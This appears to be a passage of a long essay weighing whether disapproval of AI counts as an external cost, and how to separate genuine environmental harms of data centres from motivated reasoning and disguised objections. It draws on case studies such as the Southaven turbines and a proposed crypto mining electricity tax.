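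In *On Liberty* (1859), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He did not think offence at someone else's opinions justified a restriction. He compared the offended person's claim to a thief's desire for a purse, which does not have the same standing as the owner's desire to keep it.

Mill's principle depends on what counts as harm. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin points out that if harm means only injury to people's bodies, property or finances, the principle rules out laws that almost everyone accepts, such as limits on private use of the seashore. If harm also includes distress, the principle rules out almost no laws, because anything a democracy is likely to ban upsets somebody.

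The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed treated such distress as a real external cost in 1972 and called it a "moralism". One of their examples was a sensitive man made unhappy by knowing that someone else had sold a kidney. He could in principle pay people not to sell, but there are many people like him, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The state can't charge for the distress either, because it has no acceptably objective way to measure it. The law must therefore either ignore the distress or forbid the sale. They noted that it often ignores the distress, for example by letting people buy whatever books they like. On their view, the woman in Ohio bears a cost, but no corrective tax could be set to match it.

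### Should a welfare calculation include it?

The case for including disapproval is that welfare economics normally takes people's preferences as they are. A preference about wedding speeches is as real as one about ducks, and an analyst who excludes it is making a moral judgement. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes a further argument by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They claim that anyone who judges policies by anything besides each person's well-being must sometimes favour an outcome that leaves everyone worse off.

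The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed how this can happen with personal freedom. He starts from the idea that some choices, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back, should be yours even if most people object. His best-known example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a prude and a man who enjoys such books:

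| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| The other man | The prude reads it | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let the other man be corrupted by it, and the other man would enjoy seeing the prude forced to read it. If each man decides only whether he reads it himself, the prude won't and the other man will. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it. Respecting their freedom therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome everyone prefers is better.

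The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If we count only what each wants to read himself, the prude doesn't read the book, the other man does, and there is no paradox. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, while Kaplow and Shavell think such conflicts count against principles of fairness and rights. Chang proposes letting people trade their rights. If both men prefer the prude to read the book, they can agree to that. Similarly, the woman in Ohio could offer a bridegroom $5 to write his own speech, and he could accept or refuse, but he wouldn't owe her anything just because she disapproves.

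Adding disapproval to the calculation also lets large groups overrule small ones on almost anything. If 100 million people would each pay one cent to stop a single wedding speech, their disapproval comes to $1 million, far more than the speech is worth to the couple. Chang describes a more disturbing example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority hates a small minority so much that removing it would increase total satisfaction. R. M. Hare, a defender of utilitarianism, replied that real prejudice is never intense enough for that. Chang answers that the prejudice need not be extraordinarily intense if the majority is large enough.

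Dworkin's solution is to leave some preferences out. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises a distinction he drew in 1977 between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. In the pornography essay, Dworkin imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the government satisfies their wish, Sarah gets more than her equal share, as if the constitution had given her two votes. A Nazi's wish that Jews should have less raises the same problem. Dworkin argues that utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so it contradicts itself if it counts a wish that some people should count for less. He infers a right to "moral independence", which means that people should not lose liberties just because others think their way of living is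 ignoble or wrong.

In an earlier version of the argument, Dworkin had called this a form of double-counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preference is counted twice, and that ignoring the wishes of the people who love Sarah would give those people too little weight. One can also question the later version, since counting a wish doesn't mean endorsing it. And a rule against all external preferences would exclude kind ones, such as a wish that strangers' children have enough to eat.

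There are simpler reasons to leave disapproval out of AI's external costs. If the woman in Ohio objects to chatbots because she believes they pollute, a charge for the pollution already covers the harm, and charging for her distress as well would count it twice. If she objects because she believes that every email uses a bottle of water, the extra charge would be based on a mistake. A government that counted disapproval would also have to count the pleasure of people who like the idea of strangers using AI, and if they felt more strongly than the critics, it would have to subsidise that use.

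She may still have good reasons for thinking that the speeches cheapen a wedding, and she can try to persuade other people. But those reasons don't become stronger when more people are upset.

### Mixed motives and real harms

A man who lives beside a data centre may dislike its noise, its appearance and AI itself. Noise that keeps him awake is an ordinary external cost. His wish to look out on fields also concerns his own life, but his wish that nobody should use image generators concerns what other people do with theirs. Someone may also want a distant river to keep its salmon, which is a preference about the river that they could hold without caring what anybody uses a computer for.

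In practice, it may be impossible to separate these motives. Dworkin faced the same problem with objections to the public display of pornography, which mix taste with moral views. He concluded that the law may restrict the display if this does not seriously harm the people restricted. Applied to data centres, his rule would allow a town to require quieter fans, a row of trees or a site in an industrial area, even if some residents supported these measures because they dislike AI. It would not allow a ban on image generators based only on such mixed objections.

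Where a use does real harm, Dworkin's theory does allow a government to consider its value. He imagines that both Shakespeare and pornography are found to cause crime. The government could ban only the pornography because it thought Shakespeare's plays were worth the crime they caused. By the same reasoning, in a severe drought it could cut off water to a data centre used to make advertisements before one used to read hospital scans. But Dworkin warns that officials can use such a judgement as a "screen" for contempt towards the people who enjoy the less respected thing, and that a society worried about this might forbid officials to make such judgements. Auctioning the available water would avoid giving officials that choice, though the hospital might then need money to outbid the advertisers.

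## What evidence is there of motivated reasoning, among critics and among companies?

A resident who dislikes AI reads two studies of wells near data centres. One finds that the data centres lower the water table, and she accepts it after reading the summary. The other finds no effect, so she spends an evening looking for mistakes and finds several. The developer's manager reads the same studies and does the reverse, and both sincerely believe they are following the evidence.

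Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with the second goal can't believe whatever they like, because they also try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they don't notice that the search is one-sided, which gives them an "illusion of objectivity". They often give up the conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough, so motivated reasoning should have the most influence where evidence is patchy, as it is for the water use of individual data centres.

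### What would count as evidence?

Suppose three residents oppose a data centre because of its water use, then learn that the figure they relied on was a thousand times too high. The first drops her objection, so she was misinformed. The second accepts the new figure but still objects because he thinks AI is bad for schools. His values differ from the developer's, but his reasoning about water is fine. Only the third shows signs of motivated reasoning, because she dismisses the new figure on the grounds that a technology company paid for the research, although she never asked who paid for the old one.

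*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that people usually want to hear what they already believe, so a wish and an earlier belief can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a data centre is draining nearby wells, and a small study finds no effect. Such a study finds no effect 80% of the time if the data centre is not draining the wells, and 30% of the time if it is. She should now be 77% sure, and a neighbour who started at 20% should now be 9% sure. Both would have revised their beliefs correctly, yet they would still disagree.

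Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the effects of wishes and beliefs. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of an invented study. Some rated the methods without knowing the results, to show how people judge them when there is no result to like or dislike. Both wishes and beliefs biased the participants' judgements.

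### Moral opposition to AI

The most relevant research on critics is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language about AI as about genetically modified food and vaccines. They also surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

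Outright opposition to these uses ranged from 6% to 44%, but most opponents said they would still object if AI proved beneficial. Many of their other answers, such as objecting to even a small amount of AI use, also suggested moral conviction. A single underlying attitude explained people's answers about the different uses better than separate judgements about each one.

The researchers gave some of the same people a task in which using AI would help them, 75 days after the survey for one group and 573 days after it for another. People whose moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. If scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is the gap between an average person and someone more opposed than five people in six.

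This is good evidence that some opposition to AI is moral and lasting, but much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. Someone who believes that AI art is theft has no reason to change her mind when she learns that it is useful. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that objecting to AI on principle could be reasonable but questions whether it is. The single attitude may also have a less moral source, such as distrust of technology companies, which would probably lead people to give similar answers about chatbots and legal tools.

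People with moral objections to AI usually defended them in practical terms, which is the study's most relevant finding for environmental claims. Someone who would oppose AI whatever its effects, but talks only about those effects, isn't giving their whole reason. But the study didn't test how people respond to evidence about energy or water, so it can't show that they keep believing false figures despite the evidence.

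Moral opposition to AI also can't explain all the opposition to data centres. About 70% of Americans would oppose one in their community, according to a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint*. Even if they include all of the 44% who opposed the least popular use of AI, that leaves another 26% of Americans who didn't oppose that use.

### Do people change their minds when they see the figures?

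*From Perception to Action* (2026) surveyed 77 people about the energy that chatbots use. Nearly 95% said they were at least somewhat aware of it, but 88% misjudged the amount, some guessing too high and others too low. This looks more like ignorance than a shared wish to make AI look bad. Almost half said that seeing energy data would influence how they used AI, although people often predict their own behaviour badly.

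Another experiment, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), asked people to choose between two fictional AI models. One group saw only performance ratings, while the other also saw an energy label from A to G. This comparison can show whether people give up performance for efficiency, but not whether opponents of AI reject good news about it.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's stated objections are not their real ones, because arguments about costs and benefits raise support by only a few percentage points. This is weak evidence, since giving people more information often has limited effects on many other subjects too, as Hutmacher and colleagues note. A resident may also distrust the source, or accept a figure for water use and still worry about noise.

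A better test would show half the participants a study that finds a data centre uses little water, and the other half the same study with the result changed to show that it uses a lot. If opponents of AI rated the methods lower when the study found low water use, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning. The same test would work on AI's supporters. No published experiment appears to have done this for data centres.

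### Karen Hao's thousandfold error

In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. That figure was about a thousand times too high because of a mistake over units. It implied that the data centre could use as much water as 88 million people, over four times the population of Chile.

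People tend to examine a claim less closely when it suits them, which could explain why nobody caught such an implausible number before publication. But ordinary carelessness could also explain it. Masley made a mistake in the other direction when he compared data centres with the steel industry, and motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain either mistake.

Hao published a correction after Masley challenged her, which counts against motivated reasoning. The writer Alberto Romero, in *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, praises her for this but complains that she did not change the chapter's main argument. Keeping the argument may have been reasonable, because even after the figure was divided by a thousand, the data centre could still have used about as much water as everyone in Cerrillos, a large new demand on a dry region.

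According to Bateman and Masley, the researcher behind the bottle-per-email claim thought the figure was reasonable at the time, but he too no longer accepts it and agrees that current models use perhaps 30 times less water.

Corrections often reach fewer people than the original claim. When Romero wrote his essay, he had seen no posts about Hao's correction outside his own circles. Someone who repeats the old figure without having heard of the correction is misinformed, and may be willing to change their mind.

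### Is the water issue about water?

Romero argues that the worry about AI's water use is a psychological phenomenon "wearing the costume of environmental concern". Nobody favours wasting water, so a critic who mentions it risks less than one who raises copyright and has to argue about fair use. Water is also easier to picture than electricity or intellectual property. Romero thinks the complaint lets people feel morally superior to richer, more powerful engineers and show that they belong to the right group. In his view, that is why people keep making the complaint even when they are given facts.

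Water probably does get more attention than electricity because people can imagine a glass of it, but being easy to picture could also mislead someone with no feelings about AI. Romero's evidence about motives is mostly his impression of how critics talk, and one of his examples suggests the opposite. He says friends who know little about AI have asked him whether ChatGPT really wastes a lot of water, because they might stop using it, and these friends seem to want to know the answer.

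He also treats the facts as settled, relying mainly on Masley. Masley's national figures are good evidence that AI uses a small share of America's water, but they don't show what happens in the Potomac basin in a dry summer, or in a county whose waterworks lack capacity. A critic who still worries about those places after seeing the national figures may have understood the figures well. Romero even lists the fact that data centres "simply evaporate the water" among the points that ought to reassure critics, but evaporation is the main way a data centre takes water from other users.

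Romero's theory is also hard to test. He takes critics' continued worry as a sign that they are immune to facts, but they would also keep worrying if they had good reasons. He concedes that the motives behind an argument matter little if the argument is sound.

Sarah Porter, the Arizona water expert, holds a milder version of Romero's view. She told Axios that concerns about water are largely a "substitute" for concerns about a fast-developing industry, but she also warned that national totals can hide local effects. Masley disagrees with Romero about motives. He argues that the opposition is about data centres and what people believe they do, and that it would be a mistake to assume secret motives. This view is convenient for Masley, who writes corrections, because corrections are more useful if false beliefs are the problem, but that doesn't make it wrong.

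### What residents say

The polls mostly support Masley, as far as people's stated reasons go. In the Gallup poll, half of those who opposed a local data centre mentioned its effect on local resources, according to The Washington Times (2026). Opponents also mentioned quality of life (22%), living costs (20%) and pollution (16%). Only 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI itself, which is about one in ten of all adults if 70% were opposed.

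Other polls rank the reasons differently. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports a survey of 6,872 registered voters in which about half were concerned about the local environment, but more cited household concerns such as the cost of living. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that effects on community life mattered more than power bills. The ranking probably depends a good deal on how pollsters word the questions and group the answers.

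People are more likely to say AI matters to their view of data centers when a survey lists it as a possible reason than when they explain their view in their own words. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked about five factors, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. But when opponents explained their views in their own words, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". Attitudes to AI therefore seem to influence many people who don't name AI as their main reason.

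Stated reasons can't rule out hidden ones, so it helps to look at who opposes data centres and how their views change. In Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, the Pew Research Center reports these changes over about seven months:

| Share of US adults who say data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
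| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% |
| Daily life for the neighbours | 30% | 49% |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% |
| Tax revenue for local government | 12% | 21% |

Opinion of data centres became more negative on every question in the poll, even on tax revenue, where the case for them is often good. One explanation is that people who come to dislike something think worse of everything about it. Another is that they read news about several real problems, including tax exemptions worth billions of dollars. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show what each person had read.

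Pew found in April that living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most opponents must therefore be relying on news, conversation or general attitudes rather than their own experience. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that most Americans feel they don't know much about data centres, and that this adds to their unease. Caution about a large, unfamiliar building is different from motivated reasoning.

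Political loyalty, a common source of motivated reasoning, doesn't seem to explain much here. Masley reviewed several polls and found that political affiliation made little difference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*.

A better argument in the LessWrong post is that data centres are now less popular than coal plants, which substantially raise the death rate nearby. Similarly, Gallup found that only 53% of Americans would oppose a nuclear plant in their area. People's opposition is clearly not in proportion to the physical harm. But this could be because they don't know how harmful coal smoke is or believe exaggerated claims about data centres. They may also think that a power plant gives them something they need.

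Public meetings are a worse guide to public opinion than polls. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, but people who are angry about a project are more likely to spend an evening at a meeting than people who mildly favour it.

### What companies choose to report

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan warns that we may notice motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us. AI companies and their supporters have a much clearer interest than most residents in how AI's external costs are judged, since billions of dollars depend on whether towns approve their projects.

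A company can publish misleading figures without anyone there deceiving themselves. An engineer may sincerely think that on-site water use is the natural measure because the building's meter records it. That could be motivated reasoning if she would have chosen a wider measure for a competitor. A manager who leaves out the total because he knows it looks worse is misleading readers deliberately, which is not motivated reasoning. An outsider who sees only the published figure usually can't tell which of these happened.

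Google's figures for a Gemini prompt use the median and leave out training and the water used by power plants, which probably makes AI look less resource-intensive. But they also count idle machines and cooling, which makes it look more so. Because these choices have opposite effects, they are only weak evidence of bias.

Axios cites a Bank of America estimate that generating electricity accounts for about 75% of a data centre's water footprint, so a company that reports only the water used on site would leave out most of the total. Yearly totals also hide the much higher demand on hot days.

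A leaked Amazon memo from 2022 gives stronger evidence about motive. The Guardian and the investigative group SourceMaterial published details of it in October 2025. The memo put Amazon's water use in 2021 at 105 billion gallons (about 400 billion litres), including indirect use. Amazon based a public water target on direct use alone, which the memo put at 7.7 billion gallons a year, and staff discussed the risk to the company's reputation if the full figure came out. Amazon replied that the memo was obsolete and misrepresented its current strategy. Many companies leave out indirect water use for respectable reasons, but the memo suggests that concern about bad publicity was one of Amazon's reasons.

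Confidentiality can prevent anyone from checking a company's claims. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued The Oregonian newspaper to keep Google's water use secret, arguing that it was a trade secret. The city gave up after 13 months, and the records showed that Google's use had nearly tripled in five years and accounted for more than a quarter of the city's water. A company may have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a competitor might be able to estimate its computing capacity from its water use. But residents need the same figures to judge whether a project will harm them, and when a company withholds them, residents have some reason to suspect that the figures aren't reassuring.

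Public pressure seems to have made companies more open. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all launched campaigns in 2026 to explain and justify their water use. Peter Gleick, who co-founded the Pacific Institute, told Axios that the debate had forced companies to "scramble" and become more transparent. Nvidia claimed around the same time that its newest technology could largely solve the water problem. Nvidia profits if people believe this, but Masanet's independent calculation suggests that cooling servers with warm liquid can greatly reduce evaporation on site. The claim still leaves out most of the water used at power plants.

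### Will AI cut more emissions than it adds?

The largest environmental claim in AI's favour is that it will help other industries cut their emissions. In a 2023 report with Boston Consulting Group, Google said that AI could help cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. The consultants had published the same range in 2021, equal to 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year, and based it on their experience with clients.

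If this were right, the savings would be far larger than AI's own emissions. At the average emission rate for American electricity, the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 would produce about 65 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even the low end of the claimed saving is 40 times that. So even if the estimate is much too high, AI could still reduce emissions overall.

But a consultancy's results with its clients are a poor basis for estimating the worldwide saving, because companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are likely to have more to gain than others. It is also easy to credit AI with savings that would have happened anyway. Suppose a delivery company burns 100 litres of fuel a day, and AI route planning cuts this to 90. If ordinary software would have cut it to 92, AI saves only 2 litres. If cheaper deliveries then lead customers to order 3% more, the company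 burns 92.7 litres, more than it would have burned with ordinary software.

The energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits in a February 2026 report commissioned by a group of environmental organisations. About a quarter of the claims cited published academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Most of the 154 claims were about older kinds of machine learning, and Joshi found no case of a chatbot such as Gemini or Copilot leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. The organisations campaign against the industry's growth, so they had an interest in this result too, and a claim without a citation may still be true. But the distinction between kinds of AI is important, because a company can't fairly use savings from software that forecasts wind power to offset the emissions from generating videos.

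The International Energy Agency, which has less at stake, estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, more than it expects data centres to emit. It also warned that nothing under way would ensure such widespread use.

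## How can a real external-cost claim be told from a disguised objection?

Suppose a novelist whose books an AI company used without permission tells a town council that the gas turbines at a proposed data centre would worsen local children's asthma. She would oppose the data centre even if it ran entirely on solar power, but her motive doesn't affect how much nitrogen dioxide the turbines would emit. Likewise, the developer's interest in winning approval doesn't make its lawyer wrong to call the exhaust harmless.

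The council should therefore check the claim first and consider motives second. Motives still matter, partly because a council that can't check a figure has to rely on the speaker to have chosen it carefully. They also affect what would settle the dispute. Catalysts on the turbines would satisfy a parent who is worried about asthma, but not the novelist, who wants payment for her books. She is making a disguised objection, which is an objection to AI presented as a claim about environmental harm.

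Five questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Whom does the activity harm, and how?
2. How much harm does one more unit do?
3. Would the speaker object to the same harm from a use they like?
4. Would the speaker drop the objection if the company prevented the harm or paid for all of it?
5. What finding would change the speaker's mind?

### Checking the claim

An external cost reaches particular people by a particular route, so someone who claims one should be able to describe both. A council can check well records if a resident says that the data centre's well has lowered the water table under Mill Road and forced four households to drill deeper, but it has no way to check a claim that "data centres are draining the planet". Describing the route also shows when a claimed cost is only a price effect, in which the extra money one household pays for electricity is somebody else's income. It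 is enough to identify a group and a mechanism. Demanding names would be unfair, because nobody can identify the four or so people a year who die because of the Southaven turbines, and most of the people a tonne of carbon dioxide will harm have not been born.

The size of the harm matters because a true claim can still be trivial. A chatbot prompt causes only about 0.0024 cents' worth of pollution damage. The useful measure is the harm from one more unit, because that is what a town would avoid by refusing it. Totals and percentages can make the same project look ruinous or harmless. But measuring one unit can mislead where small harms add up, as in the Potomac basin, or where damage rises suddenly, as when a grid runs out of spare capacity. Residents may also be unable to give a figure because the company keeps it secret.

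### Checking whether the harm is the real reason

If someone objects to using a litre from a shrinking aquifer to cool a chatbot's servers, but not to using it to water a football pitch, they must have a reason besides the lost water. They may think the pitch is worth the water and the chatbot is not, which is a judgement about the use. Boyd defends critics who judge AI this way. He adds that hardly anything people do is environmentally neutral, so almost nobody could criticise if critics had to be blameless.

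People may also fairly oppose the newest source of harm first. Suppose an aquifer gains 100 million litres a year from rain, farms already pump that much, and a data centre wants another 5 million. The farms pump 20 times as much as the data centre would, but it makes sense to oppose only the data centre, because it can still be built elsewhere, while cutting the farms' supply would kill orchards that took decades to grow. If the same people then welcomed a bottling plant that wanted the same 5 million litres, water was probably not their main reason for opposing the data centre.

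Preventing a harm removes the external cost, so any objection that remains must have another basis. But a resident who doubts that a company will ever fit catalysts to cut its emissions has good reason to keep objecting after it promises to. Whether people would accept payment for the harm is a less reliable test. Economists can put a value on small risks of death, but no sum entitles a company to kill someone. A mother who refuses money for her son's asthma may be objecting only to the asthma, and tribes with treaty rights to fish in the Columbia may refuse to sell them at any price. A corrective tax may not compensate the victims either.

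Someone worried about a falling water table should be able to say what measurement would end the worry, such as steady well levels through two dry summers. If no measurement would end it, the objection probably rests on something else. But a person asked on the spot at a public meeting may not have thought about it, and a clever objector can name a standard that no study could meet.

These questions are better for sorting objections than people, because many people hold both kinds of objection. The mother may also think that chatbots are ruining her son's schoolwork, and she could still be right about his asthma.

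Defenders of AI should answer the same questions. Someone who dismisses a data centre's water use as 0.1% of the county's total can ask whether they would say the same about an industry they dislike, such as coal mining. They should also say whether they support charging for the harm, since a small harm would mean only a small charge. Better arguments against a charge are that collecting very small sums costs too much, or that officials would set the wrong rate.

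### The Colossus 2 turbines

The dispute over the gas turbines at Southaven is mainly about a real external cost. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued the company behind them, citing higher risks of asthma attacks and heart disease, according to The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI’s polluting turbines*. There are homes within a mile (1.6 kilometres) of the turbines and six schools within two miles, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it has a stake in the case, but the satellite study of the turbines independently found a sharp local rise in nitrogen dioxide.

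The remedies the NAACP seeks also fit its grievance. It wants the court to stop the turbines that have no permit, order the best available pollution controls and fine the company for each day of violation, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP. In its complaint, published by Earthjustice, the NAACP argues that a permit would have required such controls and that the company avoided them on 27 turbines by never getting one. The company could meet all these demands and keep training AI at Colossus 2 with power from elsewhere.

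However, the Southern Environmental Law Center announced in *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) that the NAACP and two other groups were also challenging a permit for 41 turbines at the site. That permit requires catalysts and continuous monitoring, as Qiang and colleagues note, so the groups were opposing turbines with much better controls.

But the cleaner, permanent plant could still emit nearly 400 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year under its limit, about a fifth of the roughly 1,900 tonnes the temporary turbines emit. At about $26 of health damage per kilogram, those emissions would cause $10 million of damage a year. The appeal is therefore consistent with a concern about pollution. A lawsuit against the same data centre after it had switched to solar power and batteries would be a much better sign of a disguised objection.

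The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. According to Lawfare, the department usually argues in such cases that a private lawsuit is unnecessary because the government is already dealing with the problem. Here, the government is not prosecuting the company, and the department argues instead that shutting off the power would threaten national security because the company's Grok model is one of very few that can support critical military work.

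That is an argument about the value of the computing. If it is right, it is a good reason to keep the turbines running until other power is available, but not to run them without catalysts, because computing that valuable can cover the cost of cleaning its exhaust. It is also fair to ask whether the department would accept the same exhaust near six schools from an industry the administration disliked. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case, though that is not a ruling that the turbines are illegal.

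### A 30% tax on crypto miners' electricity

In March 2023, the Biden administration proposed a tax on the electricity companies use to mine cryptocurrency. Miners' computers compete to guess a number, and the winner receives new coins for adding the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger. The tax would have been 10% of a miner's electricity costs in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% after that, according to the American Public Power Association. It would have applied to every source of power, including plants that supplied a miner without using the grid.

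The White House (2023) made an external-cost argument that cryptocurrency miners do not pay for the local pollution, climate damage and higher energy prices they impose on others. The pollution and climate damage are external costs, but the higher prices are mostly a price effect. The White House also noted that a utility might build capacity for miners who then move away, which would waste resources.

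By Hebous and Vernon's estimates, the tax would have been lower than the harm justified. They put the right charge for American miners at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for climate damage alone, or 5.6 cents including air pollution. At the electricity price they assume, 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would have been only 1.5 cents.

The tax's design fits the harm much less well. Suppose a miner can buy coal power for 4 cents or power from a new wind farm for 6. A 30% tax adds 1.2 cents to the coal power and 1.8 cents to the wind power, which widens the price gap between them. Miners would have had to report what type of electricity they used, so officials would have had some of the information they needed to vary the rate.

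The White House answered that cryptocurrency mining does harm even when it uses existing clean power, such as the output of an old dam. That is right, but it doesn't justify charging the same rate to a miner who pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

The government also seems to have disapproved of using electricity for crypto mining. The White House wrote that the broader social benefits of crypto assets "have yet to materialize", but a corrective tax does not need to take those benefits into account. The White House also compared mining's electricity use in 2022 to that of all the lighting in American homes, without proposing a 30% tax on lighting. Miners would have owed the tax even if they had eliminated the pollution.

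However, the administration was also concerned about dirty energy that crypto miners didn't use. Congress did not pass the tax, and the administration proposed it again in 2024, as Blockworks' *US Treasury once again proposes new crypto tax rules to “modernize” code* reports. The second version appears in the Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration’s Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024), which also proposes ending tax breaks for fossil fuels. The administration may have chosen a narrow tax because it saw no chance of passing a carbon tax.

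The best argument against the proposal is that the harm comes from generating electricity, so any tax should fall on generation and depend on the source. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, made this argument in reply, and the tax attorney Andrew Leahey also argued that any tax on electricity should be broader. The institute adds that some miners run on gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off as waste, in which case mining may add no pollution.

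It goes too far in claiming that a tax on one use only moves electricity to other uses. When a miner shuts down, electricity may become slightly cheaper and other customers may use a little more, but seldom as much as the miner did. Its warning that miners would move to countries with dirtier power is more serious. When China banned crypto in 2021, mining mostly moved elsewhere, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Could Crypto Mining Taxes in The US Help Save The Planet*.

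One test is whether critics of a tax would support a better charge for the same harm. The American Institute for Economic Research accepts that a tax on generation could be justified. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't make crypto the electricity scapegoat* complains that the crypto tax would treat nuclear and renewable power like fossil fuels, which a carbon tax would not do. But it proposes no charge for emissions, and it warns that the crypto tax could lead to a tax on everyone's electricity. Someone could consistently oppose both the crypto tax and a general electricity tax because both ignore the source of the power. Still, without knowing what charge the Competitive Enterprise Institute would accept, a reader can't tell whether it objects to the design of this tax or to making miners pay for the harm at all.

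### Food & Water Watch's call for a halt

*The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, calls for an immediate moratorium on new data centres in the United States. It describes harm from power plants, water use, noise and electronic waste. Under separate headings, it also objects to job losses, copyright infringement, deepfakes, chatbots that endanger children and the growing wealth of a "tech oligarchy". The report therefore makes its social objections openly, but it is less clear how much of its case for a halt depends on environmental harm.

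Some environmental claims are specific enough to check. Residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, compare the noise of the data centres to a lawn mower running 24 hours a day. That noise is an external cost if it keeps them awake. In Mesa, Arizona, a 2019 deal let Google pay $6.08 per 1,000 gallons of water while residents paid $10.80. The lower price is a subsidy only if it is less than the cost of serving Google, since one large customer can cost less per gallon to supply than thousands of homes.

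Other claims greatly overstate the harm. Food & Water Watch repeats the old figure that a ChatGPT query uses nearly ten times as much electricity as a web search. It also says GPT-4 may use three half-litre bottles of water for a 100-word email, though one or two millilitres is a better estimate for a current model. It says cooling AI servers alone could take up to 720 billion gallons (2.7 trillion litres) of water a year by 2028, roughly five to nine times what Han and colleagues expect all American data centres to withdraw in 2030.

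The 720 billion gallons are close to what power plants would consume to supply electricity to every American data centre in the highest forecast for 2028, so the figure may include that water by mistake. Yet the group then calls cooling "a drop in the bucket" compared with the water power plants use. All these errors make AI look worse, as you would expect from motivated reasoning, but copying figures from other people's articles could also produce them.

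Preventing the environmental harm from data centres would not be enough to end Food & Water Watch's objection to them. If a company built one with its own solar farm and batteries, cooled it without evaporating any water, and paid for every upgrade to the grid, the group's proposed moratorium would still block it. Food & Water Watch wants construction to stop until there are rules for AI as well as for data centres, covering copyright, jobs, privacy, deepfakes, democracy and the distribution of economic benefits.

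The group does have an environmental argument against the solar farm, which is that the same renewable power could have allowed fossil-fuel plants to close. This is one reason it calls the idea that data centres can solve the problem by bringing their own power a "delusion". The argument is often correct, but it applies equally to a solar farm that powers a new hospital. Someone who opposes the data centre but not the hospital must think that the hospital is a better use of the power. Many people would agree, but that is a judgement about what the power is used for, not about the environmental harm of supplying it.

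None of this makes the group's environmental concern insincere. It was campaigning against similar harms from gas drilling and factory farms long before AI became an issue. It objects both to external costs and to AI itself, and a reader can accept its complaint about noise in Loudoun County without supporting a national halt.

### Answering an open objection

The novelist could tell the council that AI companies should pay writers. That would be a legitimate argument even though it has nothing to do with pollution, because governments also protect copyright, children and fair competition. A pollution tax shouldn't reflect disapproval of a use, but citizens are free to argue that the use is bad and to vote accordingly. If they argue openly, others can respond to their actual reasons.

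She may have a practical reason to talk about asthma instead. A town council can't change copyright law, but it can refuse permission to build, usually on grounds such as noise, traffic or water. People who dislike AI for other reasons therefore have an incentive to present their objections as local ones. The policies that would answer those objections are mostly in the hands of national or state governments:

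| Objection | Policies that would address it |
|---|---|
| Training on books without permission | Licences, or payments to authors |
| Job losses | Retraining and income support |
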